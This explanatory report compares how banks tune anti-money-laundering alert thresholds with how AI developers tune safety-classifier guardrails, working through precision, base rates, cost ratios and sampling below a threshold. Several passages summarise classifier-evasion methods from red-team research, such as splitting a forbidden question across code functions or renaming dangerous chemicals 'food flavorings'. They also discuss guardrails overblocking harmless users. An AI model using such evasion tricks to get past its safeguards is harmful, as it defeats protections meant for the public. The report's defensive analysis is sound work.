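# What anti-money-laundering alert systems teach about tuning AI guardrail thresholds

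## How do banks and AI developers turn a suspicion into an alert?

Banks and developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT) both use automated monitors to find rare harmful acts among large volumes of ordinary activity. A bank's monitor searches payments for signs of crime. A developer's monitor is a guardrail that searches requests and answers for signs that someone wants help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Both banks and developers have to choose a threshold, the value above which the system raises an alert or acts, and banks have been doing this for decades. The threshold determines how many harmful cases the system misses and how many harmless people it affects.

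Money laundering means moving criminal money through the financial system so that it appears to come from a lawful source. For example, a drug dealer might deposit cash from sales in a bank, then move it between accounts until its origin is hard to trace.

Police cannot watch every account, so governments require banks to monitor them. In the United States, this duty rests on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. In *Remarks of William J. Fox*, Fox (2004) said the Act was meant to have banks build programmes that protect them from financial crime and give the government information that helps prevent and investigate it. Fox was then director of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports and passes them to law enforcement. FinCEN largely leaves banking regulators to inspect the banks, through officials called examiners. Police and federal agents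 investigate the crimes. A bank need not confirm that any crime took place, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that a council of US bank regulators writes for examiners.

Banks meet the Act's demands mainly by filing two kinds of report, according to another examiners' manual, FDIC's *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025). A bank files a currency transaction report whenever a person's cash deposits or withdrawals total more than $10,000 in a business day. Criminals know this threshold and split large sums into deposits that stay under it. According to Takáts's *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), the United States added the suspicious activity report (SAR) in 1996 for this reason. Filing a SAR depends on judgement, and Takáts describes the vagueness of "suspicious" as deliberate, because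 launderers cannot stay under a threshold that has not been defined.

The dollar limits may change. In July, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reported that members of Congress wanted the $10,000 limit raised. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department was considering higher limits for both reports and might take into account how long a bank has known the customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026).

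The duty to file a SAR comes from a Treasury regulation, which the government publishes online in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*. A bank must file when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" one of the following:

- the money comes from crime, or someone is trying to disguise criminal money;
- someone has designed the transaction to evade the Act's own requirements;
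- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for the customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation.

"Has reason to suspect" is the demanding part of the rule, because a bank is still at fault if it had the facts but didn't draw the conclusion. The bank has 30 days to file a report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, and it must not tell the customer. In return, the law protects it from lawsuits over the report.

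### From a cash deposit to a report

Marta, an invented customer, owns a nail salon. She deposits $9,200 in cash into the salon's account on a Monday, $9,500 that Thursday, $9,400 the following Tuesday and $9,700 that Friday. Her deposits never total more than $10,000 in a day, so the bank files no currency transaction report.

Marta's deposits do match a scenario, which is the banks' word for a monitoring rule. One example filter in the FFIEC manual picks out cash activity between $7,000 and $10,000, and another picks out smaller deposits of around $3,000 that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. The manual also warns against a filter that fires only above $10,000 a day, because it misses people who split their deposits. Suppose Marta's bank looks for cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000 and has set the threshold at three within 15 days. Her third deposit, on the second Tuesday, meets the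 threshold, and the system raises an alert that night.

Other alerts come from software that compares customers with their own past behaviour or with similar businesses. The compliance team also gets names from tellers and police inquiries.

When an alert goes off, the bank does not yet suspect anything. An inheritance or the sale of a house can also trigger an alert, so FFIEC does not treat the alert as the "initial detection" that starts the 30-day clock. The clock starts when someone has reviewed the activity and concluded that it is suspicious. The review has no fixed deadline, but the bank must complete it within a reasonable time.

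An analyst now does the first review. If Marta's salon had deposited about $9,000 twice a week for six years because it earned that much, the analyst would close the alert. FinCEN and the federal banking regulators state in their joint *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) that deposits at or near $10,000 do not by themselves require a bank to file a report. The bank also needs some reason to think the customer meant to avoid the cash report. Examiners had long looked for records of decisions not to file, but the agencies add that a bank need not document these decisions, and that a short note will usually do if it chooses to.

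Marta's file, by contrast, shows that when she opened the account she told the bank to expect about $3,000 in cash a week. A teller also noted that on her Thursday visit she brought $12,000 to the counter, then took $2,500 back after hearing that the bank would have to fill in a form. The analyst escalates the alert, and it becomes a case. An investigator reviews her other accounts and the payments out of them, then sends the findings to whoever has authority to decide whether to file a suspicious activity report, which is one officer in some banks and a committee in others. The bank files the report. It does not have to work out where the cash came from, because splitting deposits to avoid the cash report, known as structuring, is itself an offence.

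The bank sends the SAR to FinCEN, and Marta hears nothing. Her $37,800 stays in the account. The bank may keep serving her, and it may report her again if the deposits continue. For years, banks treated a fresh review of the customer every 90 days as compulsory, a practice that grew out of a FinCEN suggestion in 2000. The 2025 answers clarified that this review was never required.

Examiners later review mainly the bank's process. The FFIEC acknowledges that no bank can detect every illicit transaction. It tells examiners not to criticise a bank that followed sound procedures and decided against filing a report, unless the failure to file was significant or the bank acted in bad faith. Some banks still file reports on activity that is not really suspicious, to be safe.

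### From a prompt to a refusal

Tom, an invented chatbot user, looks after the computers at a small hospital. He asks Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, for working code that exploits a known flaw in the hospital's old file server. He wants to show his manager why they need a new server.

A safety classifier checks the request. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as smaller AI systems that run during the conversation and stop the main model when a request or an answer looks dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, they also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text that Tom never typed could set one off.

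Suppose the classifier gives each request a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a more worrying request. Tom's request scores 0.62 and the developer's threshold is 0.30 (both numbers are made up), so the classifier fires. Anthropic sets its classifiers to let fewer harmful requests through, rather than to guess correctly about each user, so they block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, and for Fable 5, the first model in this line, it made the margin much wider than in any earlier launch.

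What happens next depends on the kind of request. If it is for code to break into computers, a less capable model, currently Claude Opus 4.8, answers in Fable's place, and Tom sees a notice about the switch. Opus has its own safeguards and may also refuse. If Tom has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. If he had tried to extract the model's hidden reasoning, Anthropic would have blocked the request without passing it to another model. No person has reviewed anything up to this point.

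Slower checks come afterwards. The developer can log the request, and some of Anthropic's other defences search past use for patterns of misuse. Suppose Tom's account sends sixty more versions of the request over the next week, each worded to evade the classifier, and the later ones name a different hospital's server. A reviewer who reads the log might ban the account. If the reviewer believed an attack was close, the company might refer Tom to the police.

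### Acting and reporting

The main structural difference between bank alerts and AI guardrails is that a bank's alert usually starts an inquiry into a payment that has already gone through, while a guardrail often acts on the user at once. Marta already had the money when someone at the bank opened her alert, but Tom's request reached the classifier before he had his exploit.

Banks have one control that works as fast as a guardrail. The New York Department of Financial Services' *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications* requires a bank to monitor transactions for suspicious activity after they have gone through, and separately to run a filter that stops payments in real time when they match a sanctions list. The filter has the easier task because it only has to establish whether a name on a payment belongs to someone on the list, although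 varied spellings make even that hard. A safety classifier has no such list, so it has to estimate from the wording of a request what a stranger might do with the answer. That is closer to the judgement a bank leaves to an investigator who has a customer file and some time.

The comparison with bank alerts holds for some guardrail actions but not others. Logging a request and queueing it for a reviewer resembles a bank's alert, because nothing happens to the user at that moment, a person looks later, and a mistake wastes some staff time. Blocking and fallback have no counterpart in Marta's story, because both change what the user receives based on a score alone. Fallback is gentler, since Tom still gets some kind of answer. A ban resembles closing a bank account, a step FFIEC expects banks to have procedures for considering when suspicious activity continues. A referral to the police is closest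 to a SAR. But a bank takes both of these steps at the end of its pipeline, after people have studied the case.

A bank has one threshold for alerts and a higher one for reports, and analysts review the cases in between. It can set the alert threshold low because an alert alone has no effect on the customer. Marta's three deposits crossed the alert threshold, and a teller's note that no scenario would have picked up took her case over the reporting threshold. A guardrail that blocks uses a single threshold for both purposes, so adding a safety margin amounts to setting a low alert threshold with no analyst to review the alerts. Many lessons from banking depend on the analyst, and these apply much better to logging and review than to blocking.

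Marta never learns that she set off an alert, so she cannot use alerts to find the threshold. A blocked AI user knows immediately and can reword the request and try again. Anthropic evidently worries about this. It charges for some requests that it refuses before producing any output, and says it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

### Counting the mistakes

Any such monitor can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways, which gives a table of four cells. The figures below are invented and describe a system that checks 100,000 cases, of which 100 are harmful. A case could be a month of one customer's payments or a single chatbot request.

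| | Truly harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 (caught) | 1,998 (false alarms) | 2,078 |
| **Not flagged** | 20 (missed) | 97,902 (rightly left alone) | 97,922 |
| **Total** | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. *Recall* is the share of harmful cases that the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 80 of 2,078, or about 4%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that the system flags, here 1,998 of 99,900, or 2%.

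Guardrail developers and testers generally use "false-positive rate" in that sense. In seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous tester put harmless academic questions to Fable 5 and defined the rate as the fraction that the classifier refused. Bankers often use the term for the share of alerts that turn out to be false, which in the table is 1,998 of 2,078, or 96%. The same system on the same day therefore has a false-positive rate of 2% under the first definition and 96% under the second, so a bank's higher figure doesn't show that its detector is worse than a classifier. From here on, this report calls the banks' figure the false share of alerts, which is 100% minus precision.

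A bank pays analysts to read alerts, so it wants to know how much of their reading is wasted. An AI developer that blocks users wants to know how many harmless users it is turning away.

The two figures can also move separately. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the detector:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

If the base rate in the example rises to 1% and the detector doesn't change, the share of alerts that are false drops from 96% to 71%, even though the false-positive rate is still 2%.

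The table also helps in interpreting the numbers that companies publish. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. This is a change in the top row's total. In the invented example, the total would fall from 2,078 to about 312. Nearly all of the drop would have to come from false alarms, because the row holds only 80 harmful cases, but the new row could still contain all 80 of them or none. Anthropic says it checked separately that the classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research requests, and that check is the one relevant to recall.

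The table's columns are harder to fill in than its rows. A bank seldom has proof of the crime, and if it counts an alert as true because it led to a SAR, it is measuring how often its own staff agree with the scenario. For AI developers, the difficulty is that "false positive" can mean a block on a harmless person or a block outside the classifier's intended scope. Anthropic has used both meanings. In June 2026 it called the harmless requests caught in its safety margin false positives, but its documentation for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". When Tom only wanted a new file server, blocking him was a false alarm according to the table above but a correct block under the documentation's definition.

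## Why are most alerts false, and can that still be the right setting?

Most alerts are false mainly because harmful cases are rare. If a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, there are 1,000 harmful conversations and 9,999,000 harmless ones each day. Two hypothetical classifiers with 90% recall would each catch 900 of the harmful conversations and miss 100. They differ only in how often they flag harmless ones.

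| | False-positive rate of 1% | False-positive rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 99,990 | about 5,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 15% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, a classifier would flag about 100,000 of the nearly ten million harmless conversations, compared with 900 true alerts. Cutting the rate twentyfold would still leave 85% of alerts false. For at least half of the alerts to be true, the classifier could flag no more than about 1 harmless conversation in 11,000.

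Overall accuracy hides the problem because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right about 99.99% of these conversations. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2022), a review of research on bank monitoring, strongly advises against using accuracy for this reason. It recommends curves that show how many more false alarms come with each gain in recall.

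Rarity explains only some of the false alerts. The deeper problem, according to *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021), is that banks don't really know what laundering looks like in payment data and seldom find out whether they guessed right. The study draws on 63 interviews with people in compliance, policing, regulation and technology. A customer who has lost money to fraud calls the bank, whereas launderers, as one European specialist told Redhead, "don't leave a calling card". Each bank also sees only its own part of a scheme that may run through several banks. A bank can therefore write a broad detection rule that catches a lot of innocent activity, or a narrow one that misses a lot of crime.

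Some banks make the problem worse by keeping their software's default settings. But Redhead doubts that bad management is the root cause, and the study's interviews support that doubt. Interviewees estimated that 50–60% of alerts raised by bank staff end in a report, compared with 2–10% of those raised by software. The teller who served Marta, for example, had already ruled out most innocent explanations before raising the alert.

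### When a false alert is worth raising

A system whose alerts are 99% false can still have the right threshold. It depends on what each kind of mistake costs.

Let *p* be the probability that a case is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative). If the operator flags the case, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP, because the flag is a mistake only when the case is harmless. If the operator leaves it alone, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

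*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the operator should flag any conversation that is more likely than not to be harmful. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to a probability of 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01%, so the operator should flag a conversation even when the odds are thousands to one that it is harmless.

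Jensen and Iosifidis describe bank monitoring the same way, as estimating the probability that a transaction should be reported and raising an alert when the estimate reaches a set value. Traditional scenarios don't calculate a probability, but a limit such as "three deposits in 15 days" implies one.

The rule can justify a large drop in precision. Suppose the operator of the classifier with the 0.05% false-positive rate lowers its threshold, so that recall rises from 90% to 95% and the false-positive rate rises to 1%. The system now catches 50 more harmful conversations a day and flags about 95,000 more harmless ones. Only 1 in 1,900 of the extra alerts is true. But if a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, catching 50 more harmful conversations is worth 500,000 false alarms, far more than the 95,000 added. The operator should make the change, even though precision falls from 15% to under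 1%.

The consultancy Datos Insights makes much the same case to banks in *Are You Too Negative About False Positives?* It reports that fraud teams budget for some losses, so they accept more misses in exchange for fewer alerts. Sanctions teams can accept almost no misses, because missing even one customer on the sanctions list is a problem, and up to 99.5% of their alerts can be false. Anthropic's wide safety margin for Fable 5 follows the same logic.

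The rule also gives a different threshold for each action. Suppose a wrongful referral to the police is 1,000 times as bad as an unneeded log entry, and a miss is still 10,000 times as bad as that log entry. The threshold for logging stays at 0.01%, but the threshold for referral is about 9%.

The weak point is the cost ratio, which is mostly guesswork. A missed request might lead to nothing, or it might help someone kill thousands of people. In the example, a ratio of 10,000 to 1 means that missing one harmful conversation is as bad as blocking 10,000 harmless ones. An operator who believed this would do slightly better to block all 10 million conversations than to run no guardrail, because blocking the 9,999,000 harmless conversations would be less bad than missing the 1,000 harmful ones, which is equivalent to 10 million wrongful blocks. Anyone who finds that absurd probably doesn't believe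 in the ratio, or thinks a block is worse than it first seemed.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats each alert separately, as if a reviewer were always free to read it. At five minutes an alert, the classifier with the 1% false-positive rate would need about 1,050 reviewers working eight-hour days, and the one with the 0.05% rate about 60. An operator with 60 reviewers who picks the 1% classifier will leave most alerts unread, including most of the true ones. Once reviewers have no spare time, each new alert delays or displaces another, so its effect is no longer limited to a few minutes of someone's time.

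It also treats every false alarm as equally harmful. At a false alarm rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 20 requests a day on 250 days a year would get two or three wrongful blocks a year, which most people would put up with. But false alarms cluster on people whose work resembles misuse, such as Tom at his hospital. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic found that one of their detectors flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers they compared it with. A biologist may forgive one block but leave after the tenth. If enough harmless users leave while the attackers stay, the base rate goes up, and precision improves because the operator has lost customers.

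Opponents also adapt. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers evading a classifier much as launderers evade a bank's alerts by splitting their deposits. Some scattered a forbidden question across several functions in a computer program, each harmless on its own, and told the model to put the pieces together and answer. Others had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that checked only the answer.

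Such tricks also make the model's answers worse. When the researchers applied two of them to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. A guardrail can therefore do some good even against people who get around it, but the formula doesn't count this benefit.

Adaptation also makes precision hard to interpret. If launderers learn to avoid a scenario, the customers who still trigger it are mostly honest, so a larger share of its alerts are false. A bank that looked only at precision might retire a scenario that was deterring launderers.

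### Where the "95%" figure comes from

People who write about bank monitoring often put the false share of alerts at about 95%. The trade press still does: a 2026 headline reads *Under AMLA, 95% false positives become a regulator’s problem*, from Biometric Update. (AMLA is the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority.)

The academic citations lead to little data. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (Eddin, Bono and colleagues, 2021) gives a false-alert rate of 95–98% and cites *Anti-Money Laundering in the EU* (Lannoo and Parlour, 2021), a think-tank report that draws on a task force's discussions. Jensen and Iosifidis write that over 98% of alerts "can be" false and cite a 2019 article by the consultancy McKinsey. A footnote in McKinsey's *The investigator-centered approach to financial crime* (2020) puts the rate at more than 90% for most banks.

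The same two figures appear earlier in *Anti-money laundering controls failing to detect terrorists, cartels, and sanctioned states* (2018), from Thomson Reuters Regulatory Intelligence. According to this article, investigators close over 95% of alerts as false at the first review, and about 98% never lead to a suspicious activity report. Joshua Fruth, who wrote it, gave no source for either figure. He ran the anti-money-laundering advisory practice at a consultancy, and he argued in the article that banks should replace their detection methods with a model he favoured. The article is a poor source for these statistics, which are estimates from someone who knew the business and had a reason to stress its failings.

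Better evidence does put large US banks close to the famous number. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of its members, with assets from about $50 billion to over $500 billion. According to its report, *Getting to Effectiveness*, these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. If each SAR came from exactly one alert, 96% of the alerts were false.

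The true share of false alerts could be lower or higher than 96%. It could be lower because several alerts can feed one report, and higher because some reports start with a teller rather than an alert. The institute also openly wants to change the system, which it calls "outdated and misaligned". Still, it counted alerts and reports at named types of institution in a given year, which is more than the sources behind the usual citation offer.

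Alert outcomes look more varied in Europe. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2018) interviewed compliance leaders at banks, mostly about their European operations. On average, 14% of alerts in retail banking led to a SAR, compared with 6% in corporate banking, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in financial markets, where banks often went a whole year without an alert leading to one. Redhead's interviewees most often estimated that 80–90% of alerts were false. So "about 95%" is a fair estimate for big American banks in 2017, but too confident for banks in general.

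EY's breakdown also shows that the share of false alerts depends on what counts as false. In wealth management, 99% of alerts produced no SAR, including 14% that the banks still thought had been worth investigating. If those count as useful, the false share falls to 85%. In corporate banking, 15% of alerts came from data errors. No threshold will fix those errors, and a bank that raised its thresholds to get rid of the alerts would lose true ones as well.

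The Bank Policy Institute also asked what happened to the SARs after the banks filed them. At the banks that keep track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of SARs. People often leave out those qualifications when they repeat the figure. In a later release, the institute itself wrote that "only about 4 percent of those SARs" led to any follow-up, as if the figure covered all 640,000.

Other estimates are similarly low. Hardy's *Suspicious Activity Reports Rarely Provide “Operational Value” to Law Enforcement Investigations* summarises a 2017 study by the think tank RUSI, in which past and present heads of the agencies that receive these reports said 80–90% were of no use to active investigations. Redhead cites a survey by Europol, the EU's police agency, which found that about 10% had immediate investigative value. But police keep most of the rest for later use, and agencies don't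 usually trace what becomes of them. A report nobody follows up this year may still help an investigator who searches for the same name in five years.

These numbers show another gap in the cost rule, which assumes that every true flag prevents the whole harm. The surveyed banks spent about $2.4 billion on this compliance work, or $150 per alert. That is a high estimate of what a false alert costs, since the money also paid for cash reports and much else. With 24 false alerts for every SAR, reviewing alerts pays if the average SAR is worth more than $3,600. If only the 4% of SARs that draw a follow-up have any value, each of those has to be worth about $90,000. A report that exposes a trafficking ring is worth more than that, unlike one that ends in a small fine.

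Banks seem content with this trade-off. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini (2023), the vast majority called their process cost-efficient even though a very high share of their alerts were false. A bank doesn't bear the harm of a crime it misses, but it does pay a penalty if a regulator finds out. Many wasted $150 reviews look like good value compared with a penalty in the hundreds of millions. An AI developer's own losses can differ from the public's in the same way.

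### What developers have published

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its guardrails, starting with *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues. The paper describes a system with one classifier on the user's prompt and another on the model's answer. The researchers trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 conversations, so a different sample could easily have given 0.25 or 0.55. The classifiers also increased the computation required by about 23%.

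The 2026 successor by Cunningham and colleagues covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers changed the design in three steps:

- They replaced the separate checks with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the question. This makes code words easier to spot, but it cost half as much again to run.
- They put a smaller, cheaper classifier in front, which passed only about a tenth of the traffic to the larger one.
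- They replaced the cheap classifier with a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to the numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer. It costs almost nothing.

In the finished system, the probe scores every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. Through December 2025 the researchers ran it in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

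The paper compares that 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, which makes the improvement look nearly eightfold. Its comparison of four systems shows a smaller improvement in refusals but more impressive results on every other measure. The last column counts serious weaknesses found per thousand attempts by people hired to attack the system.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Share of real queries refused | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts |
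|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Finished system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

Measured this way, refusals fell by about a third, though the finished system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. The large gains are in computation, which is about 40 times lower than for the exchange classifier alone, and in resistance to attack. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the finished system and found one serious weakness but no *universal jailbreak*, a single method that extracts detailed answers to all the dangerous test questions.

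Refusal rates changed so little partly because the researchers had largely fixed them in advance. For the earlier designs, they set the main classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, then measured how many attacks got through. This reverses the cost rule, because the developer first decides how many refusals it can tolerate and then accepts the resulting recall. The weight it gives to a missed attack is therefore implied but never stated.

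The two-stage design is also the clearest case of a high false share being the right setting. The probe escalates 5.5% of traffic and the system refuses 0.05%, so more than 99% of escalations don't end in a refusal, a false share that few banks exceed. But a false alert here uses only a little computing and the user never notices it, so the researchers could make the first stage sensitive. In the version with two classifiers, they set the first one's threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks and relied on the second to keep refusals down. The second classifier reviews alerts as a bank's analyst does, but without a customer file. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two tiers. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on a high-risk subject such as biology, and a second one that needs more computing examines only the conversations that do.

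The 0.05% refusal rate includes every refused query, harmful or not. On the example's 10 million conversations, it would mean about 5,000 refusals a day. If 900 of those were harmful, precision would be 18%. People seeking help with weapons of mass destruction are probably rarer than 1 in 10,000, in which case nearly all the refusals would be false alarms. The 0.05% figure also predates Fable 5 and its wider safety margin.

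Rates for other developers' guardrails come mostly from test sets, and they look far worse. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. It flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases. It caught only 54% of instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, and wrongly blocked 10% of harmless cases in that test. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models. One of the best balanced, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones. Google's ShieldGemma models and the older LlamaGuard-2 leaned heavily towards overblocking.

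A false-positive rate of 9% on the example's traffic would mean 900,000 false alerts a day, with about one alert in a thousand true. Anthropic's system isn't necessarily 180 times better, because test sets tend to include many borderline requests, while ordinary traffic is full of requests that are easy to recognize as harmless, such as those about recipes and spreadsheets. The rate can also vary widely for a single classifier, depending on which stage of a task it checks. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tested guardrails for robots, Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.68% of harmless tasks when it checked the stage where the robot takes in its surroundings, and 18.39% when it checked the robot's step-by-step plan, plausibly because a plan contains many action verbs that look dangerous out of context.

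Small tests can't confirm the low false-alert rates that matter in real use. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system that screens plans for genetic engineering, refused none of 288 legitimate research plans. With so few plans, the true rate of wrongful refusals could still be as high as 1.03%, enough to produce about 100,000 false alerts a day in the example. To show with the same confidence that a guardrail wrongly refuses no more than 0.05% of harmless requests, a tester would need to run about 6,000 harmless requests from the traffic it will face and see no refusals.

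## How do banks choose a threshold and test what lies below it?

A bank can count its false alarms by reviewing its alerts, but to find the cases it missed, it has to check payments that didn't trigger an alert. It usually does this through below-the-line testing, in which analysts review a sample of cases that fell just short of the threshold and count how many the bank should have reported. AI developers can do the same with chatbot conversations, but the method is much harder to use when the harm is very rare.

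### Drawing the first line

Banks start by grouping customers whose activity should look similar. A restaurant might deposit $40,000 in cash in a month, but few schoolteachers would. With one threshold for everybody, the bank would either flood its analysts with alerts about ordinary restaurant deposits or miss suspicious deposits by a teacher. FFIEC tells banks to base their filters on what is reasonable for each type of account, and warns them against relying on a customer's history alone. Its example is a check-cashing business, which would normally withdraw cash to pay the people who bring in checks. If the business has always deposited large amounts of cash instead, this month's deposits will match its history but still be out of line with how a check-cashing business normally operates.

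The bank then looks at how activity varies within each group. Suppose Marta's bank has 4 million monthly cash totals for small businesses, about a year of data on 333,000 customers. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The total is below $48,000 in 95% of cases, so the bank makes $48,000 its first threshold. The bank has chosen to have about 200,000 alerts a year, without using any information about crime. Anthropic's researchers similarly decided in advance what share of a set of chats their classifiers would flag.

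Over the next year, analysts review the alerts and record which ones lead to a SAR.

| Monthly cash deposits | Alerts | SARs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $48,000 to $60,000 | 100,000 | 200 | 0.2% |
| $60,000 to $90,000 | 60,000 | 1,800 | 3% |
| Over $90,000 | 40,000 | 4,000 | 10% |

The lowest band produces half the alerts and hardly any reports, so the bank might consider raising the threshold to $60,000. Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems*, a consultancy paper that deals mainly with German banks, uses the term "above-the-line testing" for checking what such a change would lose. At $150 per alert, the figure in the Bank Policy Institute's survey, the bank would save $15 million a year and lose 200 reports, or $75,000 saved for each report lost.

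Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious a miss is. Regulators may fine a bank whose misses look systematic, but they don't publish a set fine for each miss, so banks tend to rely on judgement, in a process that Deloitte calls "rather subjective and informal".

In a below-the-line test, the bank lowers the threshold by a set amount and analysts review the extra alerts. If some of them deserve a SAR, the bank may lower the threshold permanently. It would then need more analysts, so Deloitte wants an objective process that prevents the wish to save money from influencing the reviews. This pressure can affect the testing itself, as when U.S. Bank, one of the largest American banks, stopped its below-the-line tests after they turned up suspicious activity.

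Results for a single scenario can also mislead, because scenarios overlap. Marta deposited $37,800 in two weeks. If she deposited nothing else that month, her total is below the $48,000 threshold and she could appear in the sample as a miss, even though the bank caught her with its rule about three deposits in 15 days. The bank could raise the monthly threshold and still catch her with that rule. If it relaxed the three-deposit rule as well, it would probably miss her unless the teller raised a concern.

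### What a clean sample proves

Suppose another 5% of the monthly totals, or 200,000 cases, fall between $36,000 and $48,000, just below the threshold. The bank picks 300 of them at random, and its analysts find nothing to report.

Let *q* be the true share of reportable cases in the band. The probability that all 300 cases in the sample are clean is

(1 − *q*)³⁰⁰

If *q* is 1%, this comes to 4.9%, so a bank with a true share of 1% would get a clean sample about one time in twenty. A clean sample therefore lets the bank rule out shares above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. In the scenario, 1% of 200,000 is 2,000 unreported cases, a third of the number reported (6,000). As a rule of thumb, a clean sample of *n* cases rules out shares above about 3 ÷ *n*.

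The test was close to useless for Marta's bank. Only 0.2% of the alerts just above the threshold led to a report, and the share below it is presumably smaller still. Even at 0.2%, a sample of 300 would have a 55% chance of containing no reportable cases. The bank would need a sample of about 1,500 with no reportable cases to show that the share was under 0.2%.

A sample that does contain reportable cases is more informative, but still imprecise. If three of the 300 cases are reportable, the best estimate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the band could hold anywhere from 400 to 5,800 reportable cases. The bank knows it is missing some, but not whether that number is small or as large as the number the scenario now catches.

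All of this assumes that the analysts recognise every reportable case they read, and a bigger sample doesn't correct the error if they don't. If they recognise only half, the 1% limit becomes 2%, and the 2,000 hidden cases become 4,000.

The required sample doubles when the harm is half as common. The last column below assumes five minutes per case and a 2,000-hour working year.

| Share to rule out (95% confidence) | Clean cases needed | Reviewing time |
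|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 12.5 working years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 125 working years |

### What the bank has to write down

Before a US bank starts using a filter, the FFIEC expects it to look for common laundering methods that the filter would miss. After that, the bank should test its filters and thresholds periodically. It should limit who can access the system, and the compliance officer or senior management should generally approve any change. Management should document the thresholds and be able to explain why they suit the bank's risks, and someone independent should validate the system. The FFIEC also has examiners check that the filters are reasonable and that the bank adequately controls changes to its assumptions.

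New York's monitoring rule, known as Part 504, makes similar expectations binding on the banks it covers. They must test their monitoring before and after it goes live, document the assumptions and thresholds behind their scenarios, and keep checking that these still make sense. Each year the board or a senior officer must certify that the bank complies.

Neither text prescribes a threshold or a sample size. A bank could probably satisfy both texts with a sample of 300 clean cases and a well-written memo, although the sample might prove very little.

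German banks usually review their whole system once a year, according to Deloitte. Their regulator must be able to understand how the system produces its results, which is one reason few German banks use machine learning to set their thresholds.

### Looking below a guardrail's threshold

An AI developer that keeps logs can copy the banks and sample conversations that its classifier didn't flag. The earlier chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier flags 900 of those. That leaves 100 harmful conversations among almost 10 million unflagged ones, or about 1 in 100,000. A random sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to read 300,000 conversations, which would take a team of 60 about ten weeks.

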